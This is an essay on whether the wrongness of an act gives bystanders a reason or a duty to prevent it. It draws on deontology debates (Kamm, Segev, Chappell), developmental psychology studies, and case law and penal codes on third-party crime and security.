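Suppose five people are each about to commit a murder, and you can stop them all only by murdering a sixth person. Deontologists say you must not. *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology* (2016) asks why, if murder is so horrendous, we shouldn't want as little of it as possible. Samuel Scheffler gave this puzzle its best-known form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He considers restrictions that it can be wrong to violate even when doing so would minimise the total number of violations of the same restriction and have no other morally relevant effects. The last condition means a deontologist can't appeal to side effects such as public panic.

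Frances Kamm answers that constraints reflect a status people have, which she calls inviolability. If you were permitted to kill one person to prevent five murders, anyone could permissibly be killed for that purpose, including each of the five. Everyone would then be less inviolable than if the killing were wrong. A person's inviolability depends on what others are permitted to do to them, not on what happens to them, so the five keep theirs even if they are murdered. Killing the one person therefore wouldn't protect anybody's inviolability.

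Shelly Kagan objects that a morality permitting the killing would give people a different status, since others would be allowed to do more to save them. Kamm has to explain why being inviolable is more important than being "saveable" in this way. She also has to show that we are inviolable, not just that it would be good if we were.

Even if Kamm can do both, her answer gives a reason to the person who might kill, not to a bystander. Being wrongly pushed off a bridge doesn't make a man any less inviolable, so a bystander who grabs the pusher's arm isn't preserving the man's status. She may be saving his life, but then her reason is to prevent harm.

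### The drink on the bridge

Segev asks whether a bystander should stop someone from pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley, which would kill the man but save five others. She can offer the would-be pusher a drink that will put him to sleep and make him forget the incident. This would take no effort and would violate no constraint, but the five would die.

Segev thinks the intuitive answer is yes, at least for people who think the push is wrong. There is a reason to save the man, but a stronger reason of the same kind to save the five. If the bystander should still intervene, the wrongness of the push must give her a further reason strong enough to make up the difference.

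The usual accounts of why the push is wrong don't supply this reason. Segev considers constraints on doing harm, intending harm and using people, and the last two can each be read in two ways:

| Constraint | Does the pusher break it? | Does a bystander who lets him push break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't do harm | Yes | No |
| Don't do harm intentionally | Yes | No |
| Don't do or allow harm intentionally | Yes | Only if she intends the man's death, for example as a way to save the five |
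| Don't actively use people as a means | Yes | No |
| Don't use people as a means, even by failing to save them | Yes | Yes |

Oddly, a bystander violates the constraint on intentionally allowing harm if she holds back because she wants the five to live, but not if she holds back because she can't be bothered. She violates the broadest constraint on using people in either case, but Segev doubts that failing to save a man is a way of using him. That constraint would also forbid some conduct that doesn't seem wrong.

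Most deontologists think that results matter when they can be achieved without breaking a constraint. The bystander breaks no constraint by keeping the drink to herself, she loses nothing, and five people live instead of one. So the usual theories seem to imply that she may let the push go ahead, and even that she would act wrongly by stopping it. A deontologist could refuse to count the benefits of wrongful acts. Segev points out that this would remove the objection to stopping the push but wouldn't provide a reason to stop it.

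None of this arises for wrongs that are wrong because of their results, since a bad result gives everyone a reason to prevent it.

### Wrongs that nobody seems to have to stop

The intuition about the bridge is also less general than it looks. Segev describes several other cases in which the results give no reason to intervene.

In the case called Enemy, a man turns a trolley away from five people and towards one, only because he wants the one dead. Many deontologists think turning the trolley to save the five is permissible, and some of them think an evil motive makes it wrong. Even so, few people would want a bystander to stop him. Alec Walen thinks there is a presumption against encouraging impermissible acts, but that it gives way when an act is wrong only because of the agent's intention. Victor Tadros thinks there is a weak reason to replace the man with someone who would turn the trolley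 for the right reason. Segev takes this to imply a weak reason to stop him even if nobody could replace him.

A harmless lie, or a broken promise that makes no difference to anyone, is wrong on some deontological views. To test whether there is a reason to prevent such a wrong, Segev suggests asking whether we should let somebody come to harm to prevent the lie. It seems we should prevent the harm instead, even if it isn't very serious.

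In **Tracks**, a man is already lying in front of the trolley. If it hits him, it will stop before it reaches the five people further along. Most people don't feel that a bystander must pull him off and let the five die. Segev thinks this is so even if somebody pushed him there a moment earlier. But suppose the bystander arrives and can't tell whether the push has just finished or is still going on. If it is very important to stop a push but not to rescue a man who has already been pushed, she urgently needs to find out which is true. Segev says it is not obvious that the difference matters.

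This judgement about timing counts most heavily against the idea that wrongness is itself a reason for prevention. The man on the tracks faces the same death either way, and so do the five. If the wrongness of the push gave a bystander a reason strong enough to outweigh several lives, it would be strange for that reason to disappear within half a second of the pusher letting go.

People also prefer some ways of stopping a wrong to others. Segev thinks there is a stronger reason to talk the pusher out of pushing than to make the push physically impossible, and that a moral argument is more attractive than a threat of punishment. That may be because people value moral reasoning for its own sake. The constraints don't explain this preference, and they don't even seem to give the bystander a reason to tell the pusher that the push would be wrong.

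Suppose, finally, that the woman with the drink decides not to offer it, and you could change her mind. Segev finds it less clear that you should. If everyone had a reason to stop every wrong, and failing to stop a wrong were also wrong, you would have a reason to stop her as well as the pusher.

### Three ways out, and four places to end up

Segev considers three ways to explain why the bystander should stop the push. One is agent-neutral deontology, which gives everyone the aim of preventing violations. Segev regards this as radical, because most deontologists think constraints are agent-relative, and it doesn't explain why the Enemy case seems so different.

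Another explanation is that the man on the bridge has a right to protection, as Doggett's Protection View might also suggest. Segev thinks this mostly restates the puzzle. The man may fight off the pusher even though five people will die, but that could be because he is allowed to put his own life first, or because we would excuse him for doing so. Neither reason applies to a stranger whose life isn't in danger.

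An appeal to the victim's rights helps explain Enemy. If the man on the side track has no right that the trolley stay on its course, nobody owes him protection from a person who turns it, whatever that person's motive. But the appeal doesn't explain why a bystander should save the man on the bridge and not the man on the tracks, unless we assume that people have a stronger right to protection from pushers than from trolleys, which is very close to what we were trying to explain.

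The remaining possible explanation is that we should stop the pusher for the sake of his own moral record, so that he doesn't become a killer. This would explain why persuading him is better than drugging him, since drugging him wouldn't make him a better person. But drugging him also seemed right. And if somebody had coerced him into pushing, his record would suffer less, yet the reason to stop him seems just as strong. Segev allows that a parent or friend might have a special reason to care about his record.

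Segev leaves four conclusions open:

- There is a reason to stop the push, although no plausible theory explains it.
- Some better deontological theory, old or new, will explain it.
- There is no such reason, and the intuition is mistaken.
- There are no deontological wrongs. Every wrong is wrong because of its results, so there is always a reason to prevent it.

Giving up the intuition may be easier than it sounds. A bystander would still have a reason to stop ordinary murders and thefts, because they harm people. She would lose only the extra reason to stop wrongs that do more good than harm.

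This view would make a larger difference to the law. Segev argues that if there is no reason to prevent a wrong apart from the harm it does, the state can't justify punishing wrongs that do no net harm as a deterrent. It might still punish them as retribution. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy so that they and another man could eat him and survive. Segev thinks that decisions like this one to refuse a defence of necessity are mistaken as far as prevention goes, if the killing did more good than harm. On this view, there would even be some reason to hold a bystander liable for preventing such a killing.

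### Chappell's four outcomes

Segev asks what a bystander should do. Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, asks what she should prefer to happen, and argues that deontologists have no acceptable answer. Five people are each about to commit a murder. Someone else, called Protagonist, may be able to stop them by killing a sixth victim. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Victims killed |
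|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person, which stops the other murders | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to stop the other murders, but they happen anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for the sheer hell of it | 6 |

The argument in *The Cost of Constraints* runs as follows:

1. If someone can choose between a wrong act and a permissible one, he should prefer the permissible one.
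2. Bystanders should generally prefer that he choose it too.
3. Deontologists think that One Killing to Prevent Five is wrong, so they must prefer Five Killings.
4. One Killing to Prevent Five is *vastly* better than Failed Prevention, where "vastly" means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes.
5. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, because wanting to save people is no worse a motive than wanting to kill for fun.
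6. Five Killings is better than Six Killings, but not vastly better, because the difference is one ordinary murder.

Steps 3 to 6 can't all be true. If Six Killings scores 0 and one ordinary murder makes a difference of 1, then Five Killings scores 1. By step 5, Failed Prevention scores at least 0. By step 4, One Killing to Prevent Five must score more than 1 point above Failed Prevention, so it must score more than 1. But by step 3 it must score less than Five Killings, so it must score less than 1.

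This assumes only that five extra murders, with nothing gained in return, make more difference than one, not that five murders are five times as bad as one. Chappell thinks that anyone who denies the weaker claim disrespects the five extra victims. But a deontologist who accepts the other steps has to deny it and say that once Protagonist has killed someone, it doesn't matter very much whether he saves the five.

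Step 2 comes from Kieran Setiya. According to *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), he argues that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want other people to do it either. Setiya also defends step 3. He thinks that if the five can be saved only by a wrongful killing, their situation is already as bad as if they were certain to die, and killing someone else makes things worse. He even concludes that we should prefer two random murders to One Killing to Prevent Five. Chappell replies that if the damage is done as soon as the five are in danger, saving them achieves little. It is hard to see how Setiya could give their lives less weight before the sixth person is killed without also doing so afterwards.

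Setiya presents all this as a form of agent-neutral consequentialism that allows for constraints. Cox and Hammerton argue in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) that his view fails to capture some features of constraints.

One of Chappell's commenters simplified the argument by supposing that everyone kills for fun, including a Protagonist who knows that his murder will prevent the others but doesn't care. This makes step 5 unnecessary, but the argument then implies that it isn't wrong to kill a man for fun if this happens to prevent five murders. The commenter took that as proof that one of the premises is false. Chappell accepts the conclusion. He thinks the killing is permissible because of the good it does, but that the killer is blameworthy for his motive. He compares the killer to a sadistic doctor who vaccinates patients because he enjoys their pain. Unlike the murdered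 man, though, the doctor's patients benefit from what is done to them, so the comparison leaves out what bothers deontologists.

### Hoping that someone will do wrong

Some deontologists reply that morality is about what to do, not which outcomes to prefer. A commenter on *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), an early version of the argument, distinguishes preferring *that* something happen from preferring *to* do it. A deontologist can prefer that fewer killings happen and still never prefer to kill. Chappell answers that a benevolent onlooker will still have preferences about the four outcomes, and that a moral theory must at least be compatible with some sensible set of preferences.

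A bolder reply is to reject step 3 and hope that Protagonist kills, while insisting that the killing would be wrong. Chris Howard argues that the reasons not to kill come from the value of the person you would kill, so these reasons needn't match our reasons to prefer one outcome to another. Nye, Plunkett and Ku think it would be "monstrously narcissistic" to take more satisfaction in obeying reason than in saving lives.

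In *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021), Chappell argues that this makes constraints unimportant. If everybody should want Protagonist to kill, it is unclear why he should care that killing is "wrong". Similarly, a dieter who truly thinks eating the cake would be better, all things considered, should give up the diet. And if a demon will torture everyone unless we take a pill that makes us vicious, we should take it, because some things matter more than having the right attitudes.

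A deontologist can answer that people in ordinary life sometimes have a duty to work against what they hope for. A defence lawyer may hope that the jury convicts her guilty client and still have a duty to defend him as well as she can. Chappell could reply that the lawyer wants there to be lawyers who do this, so her duty does serve something she prefers. That seems right about lawyers, but it doesn't show that every duty must work the same way.

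In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell uses "quiet" deontology for the view that constraints apply to one's own acts and give no reason to want others to obey them. "Robust" deontology is the view that we should want everyone to respect constraints. He reports that almost every deontologist who has commented on his paper took the quiet view, with Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. One journal rejected the paper as "uninteresting" because its referees thought that all contemporary deontologists were quiet. This is an informal sample, but it suggests that many deontologists would rather give up the bystander's reason to intervene than defend it.

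Chappell applies this to bystanders by imagining a robot that will push a man in front of a trolley if most onlookers vote for it. A quiet deontologist might refuse to vote for the push, because that could make her complicit. But she wants the five to live, so she has no reason to vote against it. She should abstain and let the one utilitarian present decide. By the same reasoning, she should keep Segev's drink in her bag.

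Chappell thinks this position is uncomfortable for deontologists, who often argue publicly against policies such as kidney markets. In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* (2026), Chappell goes further and claims that either consequentialism is correct or morality is lamentable, and that if morality is lamentable, benevolent people should coordinate against it.

*Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* argues that a quiet deontologist who hopes for a wrong may not help it along. For example, it would be wrong to buy a scalpel for a doctor who will use it to kill one patient and give his organs to five others. But the essay then describes a case in which helping seems right. Two victims are each suffering at level 3. One man can reduce the first victim's suffering by 2, but only by raising the second's by 1, and another man can do the reverse. Each man's act seems wrong by deontological standards.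 Neither can act unless you press a button, and if you press it, both victims' suffering falls to level 2.

The essay concludes that deontology is false. A reader objected that consequentialists face similar cases, since two boycotts might each do harm alone but do good together. A deontologist could also draw the weaker conclusion that other people have little reason to prevent a wrong when its victims are better off if it goes ahead.

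Henning's rule, that people should leave things as they are unless they can bring about something better, doesn't seem to give the bystander a reason to intervene either. For her, leaving things as they are means letting the push happen, and stopping it would save one man instead of five. Unless the wrongness of the push makes the outcome worse, the rule seems to imply that she should not intervene.

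### A murder or an equally harmful accident

One could also reply to Chappell by denying step 4, on the grounds that wrongdoing is far worse than death. A commenter who isn't a deontologist tried out this reply, starting from Socrates' claim that it is better to suffer injustice than to do it. Suppose becoming a murderer, or trying to, counts as −10, and being killed counts as −1. Five Killings then scores −55. One Killing to Prevent Five scores −61, because there are six would-be murderers and one death, and the two outcomes with six deaths score −66. Step 3 holds, but successful prevention is only 5 better than failed prevention, while an ordinary murder makes a difference of 11.

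Chappell replied that this would require us to let nine people die in an accident to prevent one attempted murder that was going to fail anyway, since the nine deaths count as −9 and the attempt as −10. The commenter agreed that such weights would make more sense if there were an afterlife.

The wrongness of a harm could still give a bystander some reason to stop it, even if not a very strong one. Segev notes that people disagree about choices like Doggett's, between saving a murderer's victims and saving people from a rockslide. But suppose we can save either one man from losing an arm to an attacker or another from losing an arm and a finger to a falling rock. Segev thinks we should save the second man. If that is right, the wrongness of maiming somebody gives a bystander less reason to act than the loss of a finger does.

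There are three possible reasons to stop an attack rather than an accident that would cause the same injury. The victim of an attack is wronged as well as injured, and on Liu's account, unjust interference with a person's authority over himself is a separate evil. Stopping the attacker also saves him from having maimed someone. Finally, crime frightens people more than accidents do, which may justify spending more on preventing it. But this last reason concerns the effects of crime, so it doesn't show that wrongness matters in itself.

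On the other side, the man under the rock could fairly ask why his arm should matter less because nobody is trying to cut it off. It would also be strange if the attacker's victim lost his priority once the attacker had acted. A bystander who knocks a gun aside before the attacker fires prevents a wrongful act, while one who pulls the victim out of the bullet's path prevents only the harm. Few people would think the victim had a weaker claim to help in the second case.

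Another of Chappell's commenters describes a world that is better because somebody does wrong. Jane belongs to a tribe of 150 nomads and is about to gather food near a cave, where she would catch a bat virus that would kill the whole tribe. Two teenage boys recklessly throw a rock that injures her knee, so she stays in camp and the tribe moves on without catching the virus. Nobody would wish the boys had behaved better if it meant 150 people died.

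So wrongness might break a tie between equal harms, but it doesn't seem to matter much beyond that. If a thief is about to take one bicycle and a gale is about to take another just like it, a neighbour who can stop only one loss could reasonably stop the thief. If the gale is about to take a noticeably better bicycle, she should probably save that one. A reason so easily outweighed could hardly require even a small effort from her on its own.

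### What children and adults think a witness must do

Marshall, Mermin-Bunnell and Bloom (2020), in *Developing judgments about peers' obligation to intervene*, ran two studies with 232 children aged four to seven and 76 adults. Participants heard about someone behaving badly in front of an authority figure and an ordinary person. In a school, for example, a teacher and another student both saw somebody teasing a classmate. In one study, participants judged whether each witness had to intervene, and in the other, whether each had to punish.

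In both studies, children and adults thought the authority figure was obliged to act, but only the younger children thought the ordinary witness was too.

The youngest participants therefore came closest to accepting the inference, since they thought anyone who saw the wrong had a duty to stop it. Older children and adults seemed to require something more, such as a teacher's responsibility for her class. That fits the view that special ties create duties to prevent wrongs, but we can't tell from the stories whether participants were responding to the wrongness of the teasing or to the harm, because no story described a child about to be hurt by accident.

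Marshall and McAuliffe, in *Children as assessors and agents of third-party punishment*, review evidence that young children both judge when someone should step in and punish wrongs done to others. But their willingness to help may not last. Between middle childhood and adolescence, children become less likely to say they would intervene when they see aggression between members of different groups.

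The change with age also appears in judgments about helping when nobody has done wrong. Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2022) compared children and adults in five societies and found that younger children generally thought parents, friends and strangers were all obliged to help a person in need. Older children and adults tended to expect more of parents than of friends, and least of strangers, though the size of the difference varied between societies. So when young children say that a classmate must stop the teasing, they may simply think that everyone has to help, whether or not anyone has done wrong.

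## Theft and security systems: who has to prevent a theft?

Nobody is better placed to prevent the theft of the bicycle than the woman who owns it, yet she has fitted neither a lock nor an alarm. People who doubt the inference often argue from examples like this one:

1. Theft is wrong, so everyone must refrain from it.
2. An owner who fits an alarm makes a theft less likely.
3. An owner who could fit one and doesn't breaks no duty and wrongs no one.
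4. If the wrongness of an act gave everyone who could prevent it a duty to do so, she would have broken a duty.
5. So the wrongness of an act doesn't give everyone who could prevent it a duty to do so.

### What the owner can waive

The argument is valid, and only a fairly strict consequentialist will want to deny step 3. But it proves less than it seems to. Because the bicycle is hers, she may give it away or leave it out to rust, so she may also risk losing it by leaving it unlocked. Doing so doesn't give the thief permission to take it.

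A defender of the inference can therefore amend it so that people have a duty to prevent a wrong unless the person who would suffer it has released them. The missing alarm is not a counterexample to this version, because the woman who failed to prevent the theft was also its victim and could release herself from the duty.

Only the owner of a bicycle can accept the risk that it will be stolen. A guard who props the gate open because he doesn't think bicycles matter is taking that risk with somebody else's property. Similarly, a landlord can't accept the risk of burglary on a tenant's behalf, and a man at a bus stop can't accept a beating on behalf of the stranger next to him. A woman wrongs no one by never learning self-defence, but that doesn't mean passers-by may watch while someone attacks her.

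To test the amended inference, we have to vary whose bicycle it is and what protecting it would take:

| Who could prevent the theft | What it would take | Whose bicycle | Can she accept the risk herself? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Using a lock | Her own | Yes | No duty |
| Owner | Using a lock | One she has borrowed from a friend | No | Duty |
| Neighbour | Buying an alarm for the porch opposite | The owner's | No | No duty |
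| Neighbour | Switching on a light | The owner's | No | Disputed |

The neighbour who won't buy an alarm for the house opposite is a better counterexample than the owner, because she can't waive the owner's rights and hardly anyone thinks she must spend her own money protecting the house. A defender of the inference will have to amend it again, so that it covers only prevention that takes little effort. That leaves the neighbour who only has to flip a light switch, and the analogy can't settle the dispute there, because people who disagree about the inference also disagree about whether she must flip it.

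So the analogy shows that nobody has to install security merely because theft is wrong, but it doesn't show that people may refuse easy help to a victim who wants it. When the owner borrows a friend's bicycle, she takes on a duty to lock it that she didn't have with her own, because she is now looking after someone else's property. She has this duty even though stealing the friend's bicycle is no worse than stealing hers.

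### An unlocked front door

Courts face cases like these when a victim can't get money from a criminal and sues someone who might have prevented the crime. The victim usually relies on the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm caused by carelessness, and must show that the defendant owed him a "duty of care". Judges decide who must pay, which isn't quite the same as deciding who behaved badly. Lord Scott once remarked that, under English or Scottish law, the man who passes by in the parable of the Good Samaritan would break only a moral obligation.

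In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), which the Court of Appeal discusses in *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief got in, and the decorator had to pay for what the thief took. The decorator's lawyer relied on a general rule that people aren't liable for a stranger's deliberate acts. Lord Justice Tucker replied that the decorator was careless because he failed to guard against theft, the very thing that happened.

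Tucker based the duty on the decorator's contract, which would make the decorator much like our guard. But later judges thought a contract might not be necessary. Lord Mackay suggested that if the thief had taken a guest's belongings, the guest might also have recovered their value from the decorator, though he had promised her nothing. In another case, a firm fitted a security door badly, and years later a burglar came through it. The firm owed a duty to the people who owned the house by then, though they had never dealt with the firm.

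*Rushbond* concerned the Majestic, an empty cinema in Leeds. An architect asked to view it for a client who might lease it, and the owner's agents lent him the keys and the alarm code. According to the owner, he unlocked a side door, switched off the alarm and left the door unlocked while he spent an hour inspecting the building. An intruder got in and later started a fire that destroyed the roof and interior. The owner claimed about £6.5 million.

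The architect had no contract with the owner, and the first judge dismissed the claim on the ground that the architect had only failed to prevent harm. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the architect, who had found the building secure and made it insecure, arguably owed a duty. Lord Justice Coulson thought it untenable that a visitor must take care not to burn a building down with a cigarette but need take no care to keep out someone else who might.

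The result is different when the building was insecure all along. In *Perl v Camden* (1984), a London council owned a building that had no effective lock on its front door and where burglaries had already taken place. Intruders got in, knocked a hole through the wall into the basement of the business next door, and stole its stock. The council was not liable for the business's loss.

This case is like that of the owner without an alarm, except that somebody else suffers the loss. The council couldn't waive protection on the business's behalf, so the owner's right to take chances with her own things can't explain the decision. The law goes further than the analogy supports, because it lets people neglect their own security even when this endangers their neighbours. Someone may well think that the council behaved badly. But the thieves did the same kind of wrong here as in the decorator's case,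 and a lock would have been a simple precaution in both. The difference is that the decorator was looking after somebody else's house when he left it open, which is why he had to pay.

According to a digest of *Stansbie v Troman*, the cause of a loss from theft depends on whose liability we are deciding. If we are deciding whether to convict the thief, the thief's deliberate act caused the loss, and nobody would mention the door. If we are deciding whether the decorator must pay, his negligence caused it, because he had a duty to guard against thieves. We have to know about that duty before we can say his negligence caused the loss, so we can't show that the decorator had a duty and the council didn't by saying that only the decorator caused a theft.

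### A dark car park and a block of flats

The High Court of Australia's *Modbury Triangle Shopping Centre Pty Ltd v Anzil* (2000) is a harder case, because prevention would have been so easy. Tony Anzil managed a video shop in an Adelaide shopping centre. The shop closed at 10 pm, and the centre's owner did not leave the car park lights on after that, although Anzil's co-manager had complained repeatedly. At about 10:30 one Sunday night in 1993, three men, one with a baseball bat, attacked Anzil as he walked to his car. The lower courts awarded him $205,000, but the High Court overturned the award.

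Chief Justice Gleeson found no basis for a duty. The owner had no control over the attackers, hadn't undertaken to protect anybody from crime, and hadn't led Anzil to rely on it for his safety. Gleeson also worried about where the duty would end. Someone using the cash machine at eleven was as likely a target as Anzil, so the owner would have to keep the lights on all night and take other precautions too. The same principle would apply if the men had stolen Anzil's car.

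Justice Kirby dissented, writing that the attack "was not only predictable – it was predicted." The owner knew that someone had smashed the co-manager's car window in the dark car park, that people had tried to break into the cash machine, and that the co-manager feared worse. The lighting towers were already there, and the owner only had to keep them on a little longer. It could charge the tenants for the electricity.

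Gleeson argues persuasively against a general duty to keep customers safe from crime, but less persuasively against a duty to leave the lights on for half an hour when an employee has asked. The facts Kirby cites seem enough to show that the owner ought to have changed the timer. The decision establishes that, in Australian negligence law, a foreseeable crime and a cheap way to make it less likely are not enough to create a duty.

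American courts have gone further in some states. A chapter in a law school casebook, CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, reprints *Walls v. Oxford Management* (1993), in which a man had sexually assaulted a woman in her car outside the flats where she lived. The complex had seen eleven car thefts in two years but no reported attacks of this kind. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that landlords have no general duty to protect tenants from criminals, and considered four exceptions:

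- The landlord has a special relationship with the tenant, like an innkeeper's with a guest. The court rejected this one.
- The landlord is responsible for a known defect that foreseeably makes an attack more likely, such as a broken deadbolt. The court accepted this.
- Crime is so foreseeable that the landlord must act anyway. The court rejected this too, though courts in some other states had accepted it.
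- The landlord has undertaken to provide security, whether for payment or not. The court accepted this, but only as far as the undertaking goes.

Under this rule, a landlord who puts up outdoor lights may have to keep them working, but doesn't have to hire a patrol. Anzil might have done slightly better under it, because the shopping centre used to leave its car park lights on until 11 pm and had stopped only about a year before the attack. But the owner could have answered that the lights were mainly meant to attract customers, as Gleeson suspected, so leaving them on had never been an undertaking to provide security.

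In another case from the casebook, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the special tie was to the wrongdoer. A patient had allegedly told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who foresee such a danger have a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim, even if she isn't their patient. Courts in some states have rejected this rule. Like a parent's duty to control a small child, the therapist's duty depends on a relationship with the person who may do the harm, and our neighbour has no such relationship with the thief.

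### Making matters worse

Judges have been looking for a principle behind these exceptions. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court based it on the distinction between making matters worse and failing to make them better. The case concerned black ice, but the court applied the same rule to crime. Early one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded off a road in Buckinghamshire and tried to wave down other drivers to warn them. The police arrived, put up a sign and swept the road. Kendall left in an ambulance. The police then took their sign and drove away, and within half an hour another car skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing him.

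To decide whether someone has made matters worse, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if she had never become involved. A fire brigade that turns off a working sprinkler system may have made matters worse, but one that is merely slow to put out a fire has not. Tindall's widow argued that the police had made matters worse because, without them, Kendall would have gone on warning people.

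The judges accepted the principle behind her argument. If you know, or ought to know, that someone needs help and that you have deterred somebody who would have given it, you must take reasonable steps to provide that help yourself. But she lost because there was no evidence that the police knew, or should have known, about Kendall's efforts to warn other drivers.

This principle could easily apply to our neighbour. Suppose a passer-by sees the thief and reaches for his phone, but the neighbour calls down that she has already rung the police. If she hasn't, she must ring them now because she has taken away the owner's protection, even though she had no duty to provide any a minute earlier.

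The judges also called the officers' failure to protect drivers "a serious dereliction of their public duty owed to society at large". A disciplinary tribunal had found all three guilty of misconduct or gross misconduct. So someone can have a duty to prevent harm, and break it badly, without owing the victim compensation. This is another reason to treat compensation as only a rough test of whether a duty exists, and negligence cases therefore can't prove that bystanders have no moral duties.

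The Court of Appeal's *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police v Esengul Woodcock* (2025) even involved a neighbour who expected the attack. Woodcock's former partner had threatened to kill her, and the police had been looking for him all night. At 7.32 the next morning a neighbour rang them to say that he was pacing outside Woodcock's house and would probably attack her when she left for work. The neighbour couldn't phone her and didn't want to go over, because "I don't really want to get involved". Officers set off at once, but nobody phoned Woodcock. When she came out he stabbed her repeatedly, though she survived.

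One judge thought that the police had a duty to warn her. The Court of Appeal held that they didn't. They hadn't promised to pass on warnings, they had no more control over this man than over any other suspect at large, and there was no evidence that their call handler had stopped the neighbour from warning Woodcock herself. As in the Adelaide car park, the judges didn't think that a duty could arise just because protection would have taken so little. (Public authorities also have duties under human rights law, with the separate test from *Osman*.)

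### Whose liberty does the thief reduce?

Heidi Hurd (2001), in *Is It Wrong to Do Right When Others Do Wrong?*, objects to legal duties to guard against other people's wrongs, because such duties let wrongdoers reduce the liberty of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a man keeps a ladder in his garden, and burglars start working in the area. If he owes it to his neighbours not to leave out anything that would help a burglar reach their windows, he must now lock the ladder away. The burglars have restricted what he may do in his own garden simply by being willing to break the law, though his conduct is as innocent as before.

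Judges share some of this concern. The New Hampshire court quoted the rule in a standard textbook that people may ordinarily act on the assumption that others will obey the law.

But burglars reduce somebody's liberty whatever the law requires of the man with the ladder. If he may leave it out, his neighbours have to bar their windows or worry about being burgled. Gleeson suggested that the video shop might have closed early enough for its staff to reach their cars before the lights went out, but then the shop would have been setting its hours around the risk of crime. Hurd could reply that the shop may still stay open at its own risk, whereas a legal duty would force the centre's owner to act. That is a real difference, but an employee who has to cross the car park is still in danger.

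Hurd's objection is strongest against precautions that people would have to keep up for as long as there are thieves, and much weaker against a duty to do one thing that takes a few seconds. It doesn't apply to the decorator, because he accepted the restriction when he took the job. Natural dangers also reduce our liberty. A man who sees a child drowning in a pond is no longer free to walk past, and few people find that objectionable. Hurd needs to explain why the restriction should be worse when a person causes the danger. Perhaps it is because the thief could stop, so the burden ought to be his. It ought to be, but he won't take it up, so the theft will still happen unless someone else prevents it.

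### Crimes of standing by

Some countries punish bystanders who let an offence happen. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code applies to anyone who could prevent certain offences by acting immediately, without risk to themselves or others, and deliberately doesn't. It covers the gravest class of offences, which French law calls *crimes*, and less grave offences against a person's bodily integrity. The maximum penalty is ordinarily five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

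Simple theft is neither, because it belongs to the middle class of offences, with a maximum sentence of three years, and involves no bodily injury. So a French neighbour could watch the bicycle being stolen without breaking this law. However, the article also covers armed robbery, which counts as a *crime* even if nobody gets hurt, so a bystander who could safely stop one must do so.

Article 450 of the Spanish Penal Code is narrower, covering only offences against a person's life, bodily integrity or health, liberty and sexual liberty. A person commits a crime if he could prevent such an offence by intervening immediately, without risk to anybody, and doesn't, or if he knows one is about to happen and could alert the authorities but doesn't. The article doesn't cover theft, though it would presumably cover a violent robbery because of what the robber does to the victim.

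Theft is illegal in France and Spain, as it is in England, but neither France nor Spain requires everyone to stop an act just because it is wrong. Bystanders must act only if they can do so safely and someone's body or freedom is at stake, though France extends the duty to grave property crimes. Weinrib drew the line in about the same place when he argued for a duty of easy rescue, since he gave life and health a status that he denied to possessions.

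The penalties also bear on whether people have a reason to prevent a wrong beyond the harm it does. The second paragraph of Article 223-6 covers failing to help someone in danger from any cause, and it sets the same penalties as the first. Someone in France who lets a murderer drown a child therefore faces the same maximum penalty as someone who lets a child drown in an accident.

In Spain, failing to help a helpless person in grave danger ordinarily leads only to a fine under Article 195 of the Penal Code, while failing to prevent a killing can lead to up to two years in prison under Article 450. This seems to support the view that wrongness matters in itself. But Article 450 is among the offences against the administration of justice, so legislators may have been thinking of citizens' duty to help the state fight crime. They may also simply have found killers more alarming than accidents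 such as drowning.

### Locks by law

Legislators have sometimes made security compulsory even against simple theft. Since October 1998, new cars sold in the European Union have needed an electronic engine immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Since 1999, Dutch building rules have required new homes to have doors and windows that resist burglars. Manufacturers and builders must meet these requirements, and they pass the cost on to buyers. The Dutch building rules do not require residents to keep their doors shut.

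These rules seem to contradict the analogy, since the buyer of a new car can no longer choose to go without protection. If only the buyer stood to lose, the rules would be hard to defend except as paternalism, or as a way to help people who can't judge the quality of a lock. But theft also affects other people, because insurers spread the loss over everyone's premiums, police spend time on it, and a joyrider may run somebody over. German traffic rules require drivers to secure a parked vehicle against unauthorised use, which makes sense if the purpose is to protect other road users, since an owner can waive only her own protection.

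English negligence law has been reluctant to draw that conclusion. A bus company left a minibus unlocked outside a pub with the key in the ignition. About nine hours later, a thief driving it hit and killed a woman, and her husband's claim failed. In *Rushbond*, Coulson called it a difficult case and thought the crucial point was that nobody could have foreseen such bad driving so long after the bus had gone. If so, a company that left its buses where joyriders were known to take them might find it harder to defend a claim.

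### Cars that were easy to steal

The United States did not make immobilisers compulsory, and for years Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars there without them. According to the law firm Dechert, a trend of thefts began in late 2020, when teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" posted videos showing how to steal certain models. Cities then sued the companies for what the thefts had cost the public, not for the car owners' losses, so no buyer could have waived the claim by choosing a cheaper car.

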